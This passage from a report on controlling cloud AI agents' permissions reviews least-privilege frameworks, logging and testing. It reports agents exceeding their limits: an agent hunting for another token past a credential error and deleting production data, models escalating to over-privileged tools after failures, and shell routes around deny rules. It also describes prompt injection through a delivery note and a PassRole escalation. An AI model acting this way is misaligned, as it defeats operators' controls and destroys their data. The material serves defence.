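An option to delete immediately would solve this for scripts, but agents could also choose it and bypass the protection. It would be better to let a person mark resources as disposable when the team sets up its tests. The provider would then delete those resources immediately and delay the deletion of everything else.

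Keeping extra copies is fairly cheap. Railway charges $0.015 per gigabyte a month for storage buckets, so 30 nightly copies of 20 GB each (600 GB in total) would cost $9 a month, plus the charge for sending the data. A large database that changes quickly costs more to back up, but usually far less than rebuilding it from payment histories and emails, as PocketOS's customers had to.

Privacy law can be a harder constraint. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased in many circumstances, and companies normally have a month to respond to a request. A 48-hour window fits within that month, but Railway's monthly backups last 89 days, and an unalterable vault may hold a customer's record for as long as the company chose when it set the vault up. The shop could keep a separate list of erased customers and delete their records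 again after any restore, but it would need legal advice on whether that is enough. It should get that advice before it locks the backups, because it can't remove a single customer's record afterwards.

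## Can permissions be fitted to each task automatically?

Approvals and recovery periods deal with dangerous calls one at a time. Giving an agent only the permissions its task needs would reduce the number of dangerous calls it can make, but nobody may know what the task needs until the agent has investigated.

Let G be the operations that a credential allows and N the operations that the task turns out to need. If G includes operations outside N, the grant is too wide, and a mistake or an attacker can use the surplus. If G leaves out part of N, the grant is too narrow and the agent gets stuck. The team has to choose G at the start, but in the staging repair N grew as the agent worked:

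| Stage | What the agent knows | What it needs next |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The staging checkout doesn't work | Read the error log |
| Diagnosis | A cache file may be corrupted | Read `checkout-cache.json` |
| Repair | The file is corrupted | Delete or overwrite that one file |

Read-only access would have stopped the agent before it could make the repair. Permission to delete staging files would have allowed the repair, but also the deletion of everything else in `shop-staging`. N isn't a single set, because either deleting or overwriting the file would have fixed the checkout. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, define privilege escalation as any action outside the minimal set a request requires, but concede that this set is often unknown in advance.

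Organisations usually grant broader permissions than are needed. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a Microsoft analysis in which cloud identities used only 1 per cent of their permissions.

### Do agents choose the weaker tool by themselves?

Wide grants would matter less if agents reliably picked the least powerful tool that could do the job. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, using 11 models and 544 invented scenarios. Each scenario had a task and six tools that could each complete it. Three used ordinary permissions, and three used more power than necessary, for example by skipping validation. The ordinary tools could fail at first with a temporary error, such as a lost connection. The researchers counted a scenario as over-privileged if the agent used one of the more powerful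 tools within five turns while an ordinary one was still untried.

Six of the 11 models did so in more than 30 per cent of scenarios. The worst, Qwen3-8B, reached 64.9 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10 per cent. Infrastructure tasks had some of the highest rates, including 46.4 per cent for DeepSeek-v3.2.

Failures made the problem much worse. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in 5 scenarios, but turned to one in 13 scenarios after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two. Similarly, when the PocketOS agent met a credential error, it looked for a token that would get it past the error.

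Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce its over-privileged tool choices. In one small model, it cut the score for harmful behaviour from 67.4 to 10.5 per cent, but the rate of over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8 to 62.5 per cent. In another model, that rate rose. Training directly on tool choice worked better and brought Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged choices down to 27 per cent.

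These rates suggest that a team shouldn't leave the choice of tool to the model, but they don't predict how often a cloud agent will overreach. The tools were simulated, and every scenario included a weaker tool that was good enough, which real tasks may not have.

### Working out what each call needs

Sharma and Grossman (2026) designed AC4A, a framework for agents that use APIs or web pages. It arranges an application's resources in a tree, and each permission combines a branch of the tree with an action. When the agent makes a call, the application's own code works out which permissions that call needs. AC4A subtracts the permissions the agent holds and refuses the call if any remain.

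If Railway had such a tree, the PocketOS request could have gone like this, even if the agent had held permission to delete any staging volume:

```
Held     Environment(staging)::Volume(?)                 delete
Call     volumeDelete("3d2c42fb-...")
Needed   Environment(production)::Volume(3d2c42fb-...)   delete
Left     Environment(production)::Volume(3d2c42fb-...)   refuse
```

The question mark stands for any volume. The check works because the application looks up the volume's environment itself rather than relying on an argument that the model wrote.

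AC4A relies entirely on that look-up being correct. For Railway, the code would also have to account for the fact that deleting a volume affects its backups, or the agent could damage them without permission. A provider with thousands of operations would need to get the look-up right for every one.

The framework works out which permissions a call needs, but it doesn't decide which ones a task should have, and a person still has to grant them. Sharma and Grossman demonstrate AC4A with two case studies, a game of tic-tac-toe and a flight booking that involves Outlook Calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet. These illustrate how the permissions work but don't measure how often attacks succeed.

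### Writing a policy from the user's request

ToolFence, which Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, describe, uses a language model to write the permissions. It works in four steps:

1. A separate model reads the user's request and a trusted list of tools. It never sees web pages, logs or other outside text.
2. It writes a set of capabilities, each of which names a tool, limits its arguments and sets how many times the agent may use it.
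3. Ordinary software checks every call against the capabilities.
4. If a call needs a capability that doesn't exist, a second isolated model decides whether the user's request justifies it. After an approval, the agent has to propose the call again.

For the staging repair, the first model might write this:

```
tool        delete_file
container   must be "shop-staging", as in the request
file        must come from the output of read_log
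uses        1
```

If an attacker writes "empty `shop-production`" in a delivery note, the check blocks the action because `shop-production` is the wrong container. A list of permitted tools would miss this attack, because it uses a permitted tool on the wrong target.

The limit on the file is weaker because the delivery note is also in the log. An attacker could name a different staging file there, and the name might pass if the rule doesn't identify the part of the log precisely enough. Allowing only one use would at least limit the damage to one file.

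A deletion that the first model didn't predict would need the second model's approval. This allows for unexpected repairs, but the agent writes its proposal after reading the log, so an attacker may have used the log to influence the proposal that the second model reads.

Li and colleagues tested ToolFence with GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen3-max, Gemma-3-27B and Llama 3.3-70B on four sets of attacks. The results for Qwen3-max were:

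| Test set | Where the attack comes from | Attack success without → with ToolFence | Tasks completed when not under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Text the agent reads while working | 21.2% → 0% | 66.3% → 64.3% |
| ASB | The agent's surroundings and stored memory | 40.2% → 4.2% | 71.5% → 67.2% |
| MCPTox | Tool descriptions | 38.1% → 6.1% | 67.2% → 65.4% |
| AgentLAB | Instructions spread over a long task | 76.3% → 29.4% | 62.4% → 61.1% |

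Nearly three in ten of the AgentLAB attacks still succeeded, and this result matters most for infrastructure work, which often takes many steps. On a subset of runs, ToolFence had a runtime overhead of 1.63×, compared with 12.95× for CaMeL, an earlier defence that runs each task in its own interpreter. CaMeL also stopped every AgentDojo attack, but completed only 43.1 per cent of the ordinary tasks.

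### Letting the provider work out which calls to expect

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes PAuth, in which the service that receives the calls interprets the task. The user signs the task's text, and the agent program sends it to every service involved. A model at each service translates the text into a short program. Ordinary code then extracts the calls the service should expect, including formulas for their arguments.

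In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of a credit card balance from a bank account. If the balance is $1,200, the bank accepts a payment of $300 but not $301. The card company signs the balance it reports, so the agent can't give the bank a different figure. A cloud provider could treat a request to double the staging database's storage in the same way:

```
resize("staging-db", 2 * getSize("staging-db"))
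```

If the database has 20 GB, the provider accepts an increase to 40 GB and asks the developer about anything else. An OAuth scope fixed in advance couldn't express this rule, because the allowed size depends on the current size, which the agent reads during the task.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 legitimate tasks and 634 calls that departed from them, covering banking, Slack, travel, office work and shopping. PAuth accepted every legitimate task, and the service asked the user about every wrong call. Parkinson and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic that users of its coding agent approved 93 per cent of permission prompts, so some of the wrong calls might get through in practice.

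The approach suits tasks whose text determines the calls. In the staging repair, however, a model gets the name of the file to delete by reading a log. PAuth represents such a value with a placeholder that no real value can match, so the provider would ask the developer before accepting the deletion.

It would also require a provider such as AWS to run a model on its customers' tasks and check each call against the result. Customers would have to let the provider read those tasks in full, including any confidential reasons for wanting a change.

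### Changing permissions as the work proceeds

Another approach is to reconsider the agent's access at every step. AgenTRIM (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) first examines a tool's code and records of its past behaviour to establish what it does, which could expose a tool falsely labelled "read-only". While the agent works, AgenTRIM filters the tools available at each step and checks the calls. The staging agent might have only reading tools during diagnosis and get a deletion tool for the repair. This requires recognising when the diagnosis is over, and an attacker would try to trigger the switch early. On AgentDojo, Betser and colleagues report a substantial drop in successful attacks and high task performance.

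Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic least privilege, in which an agent starts with a small baseline of access and can request more, up to a limit its owner sets. Access beyond the baseline expires automatically and uses up a budget that refills over time. The agent can see how much of the budget each option would use, and can give access back early to save some of it.

Without the surcharge for repeated requests, the price per minute is

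cost = s × (sum of the weights of the extra permissions held)

The suggested weights are 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The multiplier s rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination. In the paper's example, the combination is text from outsiders, sensitive data and a way to change or send things. The multiplier is 1.5 for an agent with one of these and 3 for an agent with two. The system refuses any request that would give the agent all three, regardless of its remaining budget.

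Suppose the staging agent has read customers' delivery notes. Reading the storage container would use 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Adding permission to write would raise the total to (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. In a simulated code repair at similar rates, an agent that reads for six minutes and then writes for six uses 93 units of a 600-unit budget. Requesting both kinds of access for 20 minutes at the start would use 240.

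Charging for access by the minute works poorly for deletion, which can take only seconds. At the simulation's price for reading and writing, nine seconds of access would cost about two units. Parkinson and colleagues recognise that harm can happen in seconds, and recommend either forbidding operations whose misuse nobody can reverse or requiring approval for each use.

Forbidding the combination can also block legitimate work. If the staging log contained real customers' addresses as well as their notes, the agent would already have two of the three elements, so the system would refuse the deletion. Closing the log wouldn't help, because its contents would still be in the agent's conversation.

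### Do models respond to a visible price?

No experiment has tested the elastic proposal itself, but part of it depends on whether a model will choose a less powerful permission when it can see a rating for each one. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested this in October in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, using eight models and Yang and colleagues' 544 scenarios. They added a note rating the privilege of each tool to its description, such as "administer, cost 9/10", and compared this with a written instruction to use the least privilege necessary. Each ordinary tool failed on the first attempt but worked on a retry.

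For Qwen3.5-397B, the results were:

| What the model received | Used a powerful tool too early | Used a powerful tool at any point | Finished without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Price notes | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The notes alone halved the early use of powerful tools but hardly changed the final result. In one scenario, the model tried all three ordinary tools, saw each fail once, and then used the powerful tool anyway. When it was also given the instruction, it retried the first tool and succeeded.

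The content of the notes mattered, since notes about response times in the same format did not reduce early use of powerful tools in any of the eight models. Giving Qwen3.5-397B both the notes and the instruction lowered the share of tasks it completed from 96.0 per cent to 90.4 per cent.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a powerful tool, but when it had neither notes nor the instruction, it completed only about a fifth of the tasks. It usually tried each ordinary tool once and then reported the failure. The benchmark counts that as an incomplete task, though on a production database, stopping and reporting the failure may be the best outcome.

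### How far the tests apply to cloud infrastructure

None of these tests ran against a live cloud infrastructure API. Yang and colleagues simulated the tools for their infrastructure tasks. AC4A's case studies used real services, but none that manage servers or databases. The tests of ToolFence and PAuth relied heavily on AgentDojo, whose tasks cover areas such as banking, travel and office work.

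PAuth's perfect score is little evidence of how it would handle tasks that begin with an investigation. A request to pay a bill specifies the result, whereas "the staging checkout doesn't work" only describes a symptom. The attacks may also have been too easy. In AgentLAB, for example, the attack texts are fixed in advance, so they can't adapt to ToolFence. An attacker who knew about ToolFence's second model could write text meant to get that model's approval.

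### Ambiguous and incomplete requests

Some requests have several reasonable meanings. Sharma and Grossman describe an agent that makes room for a meeting by deleting existing calendar events. A cloud agent asked to free up space in staging might delete old logs, or it might delete test orders that a colleague needs.

Sharma and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate problem from authorization. They point out that even a clear request to transfer $100 to Bob requires an OAuth permission to make transfers in general. They suggest the agent restate an unclear task and have the user confirm it, as a travel agent reads back an itinerary.

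That works when a request is ambiguous, but the staging request was incomplete. The developer knew what she wanted, but neither she nor the agent knew that a file was corrupted, so a confirmation at the start could not have included it.

PAuth's way of handling unknown values offers a solution. The agent can find the value first, add it to the task's text with highlighting, and ask the user to sign the new version. In the staging repair, the agent would diagnose the problem with read-only access, then ask the developer to sign "delete `checkout-cache.json` in `shop-staging`". The provider could then check that the call exactly matches what she signed. She would still have to judge whether the diagnosis was right, since the filename might have come from an attacker.

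### When the model writes the wrong policy

Like a deny rule that fails to apply, an overly broad policy may go unnoticed until an agent uses the extra permissions. If the model misinterprets "the test site" as the wrong environment, the policy permits the repair there and blocks it in the environment the user meant.

PAuth reduces the risk by giving the translating model no access to outside data and checking its program against a strict grammar. After three failed attempts, it authorises nothing. However, a program that passes the grammar check can still act on the wrong target. The paper argues that most translation errors will lead to unnecessary questions instead of unauthorised calls. This is plausible when the program is missing a step, but less so when the model has misunderstood the environment.

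Keeping outside text away from the model is also hard because developers often paste error messages into their requests. If the developer pastes the log that contains the delivery note, the attacker's words become part of the request that ToolFence and PAuth treat as trusted.

Ji and colleagues object more generally that a defence based on a language model gives attackers another model to attack. Their own system, SEAgent, uses fixed labels and rules, and stopped all the attacks in its tests. However, Ji and colleagues assume that an agent exceeds its task only when someone prompts it to. Yang and colleagues' results and the PocketOS deletion contradict this. With fixed rules, the team also still has to work out which permissions a new task needs.

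Choosing a task's permissions is much harder than enforcing them, and *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) avoids automating that choice by having researchers write each task's permitted actions and resources by hand. The model can't add to them, and the service refuses anything else. In a check of tokens tied to a secret key, all eight planned cases produced the intended result, including one with a stolen token and one with an action outside the permitted set.

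### Permitted calls that are harmful together

Suppose the developer asks her agent to set up a test server like the live one. The agent has permission to create servers and permission to attach a role to a server, which AWS calls `iam:PassRole`. Both are reasonable for the task, and the agent's own role has an explicit deny on deleting production files. It could still delete them:

1. The agent creates a server and attaches `ShopAdminRole`, a powerful role that the company's servers may use.
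2. It includes a startup script, which the server runs automatically.
3. The script gets temporary credentials for `ShopAdminRole` and deletes the files.

The deny rule doesn't apply to the deletion because the request comes from a different role. No single call by the agent deletes anything, so a system that checks each call separately could allow them all. The agent could do this by accident, for example by copying the live server's role because the developer asked for a similar server, then running a clean-up script meant for staging.

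The team can prevent this by limiting which roles the agent may attach:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "iam:PassRole",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/ShopStagingServerRole"
}
```

This works as long as no other policy lets the agent attach a stronger role and `ShopStagingServerRole` stays weak. A policy written for one task would need the same limit, but the developer's request doesn't name a role, so the model writing the policy would have to choose one.

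The forbidden combinations in the elastic proposal address the same kind of problem. Parkinson and colleagues cite a reported attack in which an instruction in a public code repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. Reading private code and publishing to a public repository are both normal for a coding agent, but doing both is dangerous in a session that also contains a stranger's instructions.

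The proposal would catch the server example only if it counted everything `ShopAdminRole` can do as part of the agent's own access. Parkinson and colleagues call this complete accounting their most demanding assumption, because tools and servers often have credentials that the permission system didn't issue. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and identifies two main unresolved gaps, which are limits on the combined effect of calls and enforcement while the agent is running. AWS Greenlight looks for dangerous combinations in advance, but it can find only those included in its description of the system.

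### Should permission depend on the agent's purpose?

Some security writers want access decisions to take account of why an agent is acting. Help Net Security's *Securing agentic AI with intent-based permissions* argues that a list of actions can't distinguish a routine clean-up from an unauthorised deletion. In its example, an agent may read customers' personal data to resolve a support ticket but not to train a model. An ordinary policy can't distinguish these uses if the same agent reads the same records.

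The objection is that a provider can't observe purpose, so it has to infer it from the conversation or accept what the agent reports. An agent under an attacker's influence can report a legitimate-sounding purpose, and a model that infers the purpose can be wrong or manipulated, as Ji and colleagues warn. Unlike "no deletion in production", which a provider can enforce on every call, a rule such as "no deletion for a bad reason" is only as reliable as the provider's ability to recognise the reason.

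The incidents also suggest that an agent's purpose is often the wrong thing to check. The PocketOS agent was trying to fix a credential problem in staging, and Grigorev's agent was trying to remove duplicate resources. Both aims were legitimate, so a check on purpose might well have approved the calls. The agents needed a limit on what they could delete.

Purpose matters more when requests share the same action and target, as with the support ticket. Even then, the provider controls only whether the agent can read the data. An agent given permission to read data for one purpose can then use it for another, unless something also restricts where the data can go.

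Help Net Security recommends keeping action-based permissions and adding checks on an action's purpose, starting with the riskiest work. These checks should only narrow the permissions that people have set. If F is a fixed set of permissions chosen by people and I is the set that a model considers appropriate for the task, the agent should get F ∩ I. The task fails if the model makes I too narrow, but even if an attacker persuades the model to make I as wide as possible, the agent gets no more than F.

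The shop could do this with existing AWS session policies. `repair-agent`'s role would allow reading and deleting in `shop-staging` and nothing in production. Each job would start with a read-only session, and after the diagnosis the server that opens sessions would add permission to delete a single file. A successful attack on the model could delete the team's staging files, so F should contain only what the team can do without or knows how to restore.

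## How can anyone check that the controls hold?

To check the shop's controls, the team needs to know whether AWS refuses the calls it should and how often the agent attempts something harmful. IAM makes the same decision on the same request under the same policies, so the team can check whether a call is refused by analysing the policies or by sending the request once. A model can act differently on two runs of the same task, so the team can only estimate the rate of harmful attempts, using repeated trials.

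An agent may have permission to delete production files even if it never tried to in testing. And even if a policy blocks every production deletion, the team still won't know how often the agent will overwrite the wrong file in staging. To check both what the agent is allowed to do and how often it makes mistakes, the team needs a record of its calls.

### What CloudTrail records

When a call passes through one of AWS's MCP servers, AWS puts the server's name in three fields of the log entry for the resulting operation. If the deny rule for marked calls blocked the staging agent's deletion, the main fields would look roughly like this:

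```json
{
  "userIdentity": {
    "arn": "arn:aws:sts::111122223333:assumed-role/DeveloperRole/dev-laptop",
    "invokedBy": "aws-mcp.amazonaws.com"
  },
  "eventSource": "s3.amazonaws.com",
  "eventName": "DeleteObject",
  "sourceIPAddress": "aws-mcp.amazonaws.com",
  "userAgent": "aws-mcp.amazonaws.com",
  "errorCode": "AccessDenied",
  "eventCategory": "Data"
}
```

The `invokedBy` field is the best one to search, since callers can fake the user agent.

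CloudTrail also logs the tool call. According to the AWS documentation, this second entry, `CallTool`, includes an exact copy of the tool's parameters, the reply, a session identifier and how long the call took. For `call_aws`, the parameters should include the command that the model wrote. Other servers record less. In a sample entry from AWS's *Logging Amazon SageMaker Unified Studio MCP calls using Amazon CloudTrail*, asterisks replace the tool's arguments.

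The team may find neither entry, because both are data events, which CloudTrail doesn't record until the customer switches them on. AWS charges extra for them and warns that a busy gateway can generate thousands of entries in a short time. Operations on S3 files are always data events, so without this setting the log would also omit a deletion the developer made from her own terminal.

AWS's April post on MCP classifies every operation its MCP servers carry out as a data event. Two other AWS sources contradict this. The SageMaker page shows an MCP server adding work to a data-processing cluster, which CloudTrail logs as a management event, a type it records by default. In *CloudTrail*, an undated AWS training exercise, an agent searches management events and finds its own earlier server launch. The event type seems to depend more on the kind of operation than on whether it went through an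 MCP server.

A team can check this by making one call through the server and looking for it in the log, though it may have to look in more than one region. Classmethod's *AWS MCP Server has been announced for use in Preview at #AWSreInvent* describes setting up the server for `us-west-2` and finding the log entries in `us-east-1`.

If the shop runs its own MCP server, the session tag appears in the `AssumeRole` entry, which is logged when the session opens. AWS suggests matching session names to connect a later deletion to that entry. The shop's server calls every session `shop-mcp`, so the team should first give each session a different name.

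### What the log leaves out

AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events* describes every field in an ordinary entry. The fields cover the caller, the operation, its parameters and the result. Like the request context, they leave out the developer's instruction and the model's reason. The `CallTool` entry is more informative because it contains the command, but the team would still need the agent program's transcript to learn that the idea came from a delivery note.

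Calls from the agent's shell look like the developer's own, so counting log entries with `invokedBy` understates what agents do. S3's log entries also omit any call that a gateway or the agent's own software refuses, because the request never reaches S3.

AWS's ordinary log files also leave out the condition keys that it evaluated, which can make it hard to work out why a rule did or didn't apply. AWS can log these keys only in an event data store, a searchable log database, that the customer has configured to include them. Even in a configured store, events for deleted resources have no resource tags, so a search for deletions of anything tagged `production` would miss them.

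### Testing one deletion by several routes

Suppose `DeveloperRole` has the policy that lets the developer delete staging files but denies the same deletion through AWS's MCP servers. The team can test it with one operation, deleting a file from `shop-staging`:

| Caller and route | Expected result | Expected log entry for the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, from her terminal | File deleted | `DeveloperRole`, her address, no `invokedBy` |
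| Agent, through the AWS MCP Server | Refused by the deny rule | `DeveloperRole`, `invokedBy` names the server, `AccessDenied` |
| Agent, through the shell | File deleted | Same as the developer's |
| Sub-agent with the agent's credential, through the AWS MCP Server | Refused by the deny rule | Same as the agent's through that server |
| Sub-agent with its own read-only role, through the shell | Refused, because nothing allows it | The sub-agent's role, her address, `AccessDenied` |

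The third row confirms the known gap for calls from a shell.

The tests need some care to avoid false passes:

1. Switch on data events for `shop-staging` and confirm that a known request appears in the log.
2. Create a new file for each test. S3 reports success even when the file to be deleted doesn't exist.
3. Send the calls from a fixed script. If the team asks the model to delete a file and the model declines, AWS never evaluates the policy.
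4. Read a file by each route as well, which should succeed. Otherwise an expired credential could look like a working deny rule.
5. Check whether the file still exists, and compare the log entry with the expected one.

Running each test once is enough until something changes, but AWS may be the one that changes it. When AWS withdrew its separate MCP permissions, the old deny rules stopped working, and a nightly run of these tests would have shown this the next morning.

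Formal analysis of the policies is still useful because a few tests can't cover every combination of role, operation and resource. But a live test can reveal that someone attached the policy to the wrong role. The result also depends on where the check takes place. Surapani and colleagues illustrate this by following one denied call from a person's instruction to the audit record under different arrangements.

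### Does anyone know everything an agent can reach?

The test plan covers only the routes and credentials that the team knows about. On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the United States' cybersecurity agency, announced guidance on agents that it had written with the National Security Agency (NSA) and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The recommendations in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) include several that bear on an agent's reach:

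- Keep a registry of trusted agents, tie each identity to approved roles, and regularly compare the registry with the agents actually running.
- Deny access to any agent or cryptographic key that isn't in the registry.
- Limit permissions to the exact resources, operations and times needed.
- Log changes to identities and privileges, and audit them for drift.

The agencies also advise against giving agents broad access and recommend using them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. To protect the audit trail, they advise denying agents write access to logs.

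Larry Kovalsky, a director at the security company Netskope, summarises the guidance more strongly in an article for MeriTalk. He says its core instruction is to know exactly what an agent can reach before granting it access, and to keep that inventory up to date. He calls this a named federal security requirement. The agencies' text does not give that instruction in those words, and its recommendations are not binding.

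A registry of agents and roles also doesn't list everything an agent can reach. PocketOS could have registered its coding agent correctly and still overlooked the domain token in an unrelated file. To list what the staging agent can reach, the shop would have to find every credential in the files and settings the agent can read, then work out what each one permits, including through any roles it can assume or attach to a server. The list could be out of date as soon as a developer saved another key.

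Kovalsky's example of the danger is Drift, a sales chat agent that companies connected to their Salesforce accounts. In August 2025, attackers stole its OAuth tokens and used them to take data from more than 700 organisations. The tokens gave the attackers the same broad access that Drift used for its own work.

There is little evidence of how many organisations could produce such an inventory. Kovalsky cites a May 2026 survey of 275 IT and security leaders in the US federal government, in which 24 per cent reported high or complete visibility into AI systems' use of APIs. Netskope, which sells products for this problem, sponsored the survey, so the figure isn't independent. Respondents also reported what they believe they can see, which may be more than they could list.

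A review by Surapani and colleagues provides some independent support. They say every consequential action should be traceable to a person, stay within what that person delegated, and be open to challenge afterwards. They judge that few documented deployments reliably achieve all three. But the review assesses published work and doesn't give the share of organisations that could follow the agencies' advice.

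### What 300 clean trials show

The team could estimate how often the agent attempts something harmful by running it in a disposable copy of the shop. The team should first define what counts as a harmful attempt, for example any attempt to delete data that the task doesn't require deleting, even if AWS blocks it.

Suppose the agent completes 300 tasks without a harmful attempt. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no harmful attempts in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95 per cent upper limit, the team finds the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance:

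```
(1 - p)^300 = 0.05
p = 1 - 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099
```

The trials therefore still allow a true rate of about 1 per cent, or about 100 harmful attempts in 10,000 tasks. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer for long runs:

| Trials without a harmful attempt | Upper limit on the rate | Attempts in 10,000 tasks at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
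| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

One harmful attempt in the 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent. The true rate may be far below these limits, but the team would need many more trials to show it.

The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the agent's real work. Running the same checkout repair 300 times mostly tests the agent on that repair. The PocketOS agent searched for another token after a credential error, and trials with no credential errors wouldn't test for that behaviour. Attacks are even harder to represent in trials, because an attacker can try many versions of a hostile instruction and keep using the one that works.

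The number of attempts that succeed depends on the controls. Suppose the agent makes 100 harmful deletion attempts, 80 through AWS's MCP server and 20 through the shell. The deny rule for marked calls stops only the 80 MCP calls. If the agent instead has its own role without permission for any of those deletions, and can't reach another credential, AWS refuses all 100. The team then knows those deletions will fail without having to estimate precisely how often the agent attempts them.

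### Why a new model needs new trials

The 300 trials tested one model with a particular set of tools and instructions. When the team switches to the model's successor, it has no trials of the new model. It can't combine 300 clean runs of each model into 600 without assuming that both have the same failure rate, which is what it needs to find out.

Yang and colleagues found large differences in how often models chose over-privileged tools, but they compared models from different companies, so their figures don't show how much a typical update changes a model's behaviour. A successor could be safer on average but less safe on the shop's tasks. For example, if it is more persistent after an error, it may repair more checkouts but turn to the shell more often when the MCP server refuses a call.

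The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies also warn that agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated. They add that existing tests can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real use. In their view, these problems make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. They recommend repeating evaluations throughout development with different models, tools and access, and expanding an agent's access in stages.

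The policy tests mostly carry over to a new model. IAM doesn't check which model sent a request, so an explicit deny still applies to the same request after the switch. The team needs new policy tests only if the change also brings new tools, credentials or routes to the API.

### Measuring what a control costs

A policy that denied every request would stop every attack and make the agent useless. To compare controls fairly, the team needs to look at several results together:

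| Criterion | What the shop could measure |
|---|---|
| Attacks prevented | How many planted attacks succeed with the control on and off |
| Wrongful denials | How many refused calls the task legitimately needed |
| Burden on users | Approval requests and minutes of attention per task |
| Delay | Time per task with the control on and off |
| Fit with existing IAM | Roles, policies and code that the team has to change |
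| Audit records | How many sampled calls the team can trace to a person and a task |

AWS's two posts on MCP access cover the last two criteria by explaining how the condition keys work with existing policies and what CloudTrail records, but they report no measured results for the first four. Papers on research systems such as ToolFence report some of these figures, though not for live cloud infrastructure. A customer can fill some of the gaps itself. The `CallTool` entry includes the tool's execution time, and the customer's team can use CloudTrail's error codes to list refused calls for review.

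Wrongful denials matter even at low rates because they add up over a task. If a control wrongly refuses 1 per cent of legitimate calls, independently of one another, a task with 50 calls has about a 61 per cent chance of finishing without a wrongful refusal (0.99 to the power of 50). An agent that is wrongly refused may also try the same operation through the shell.
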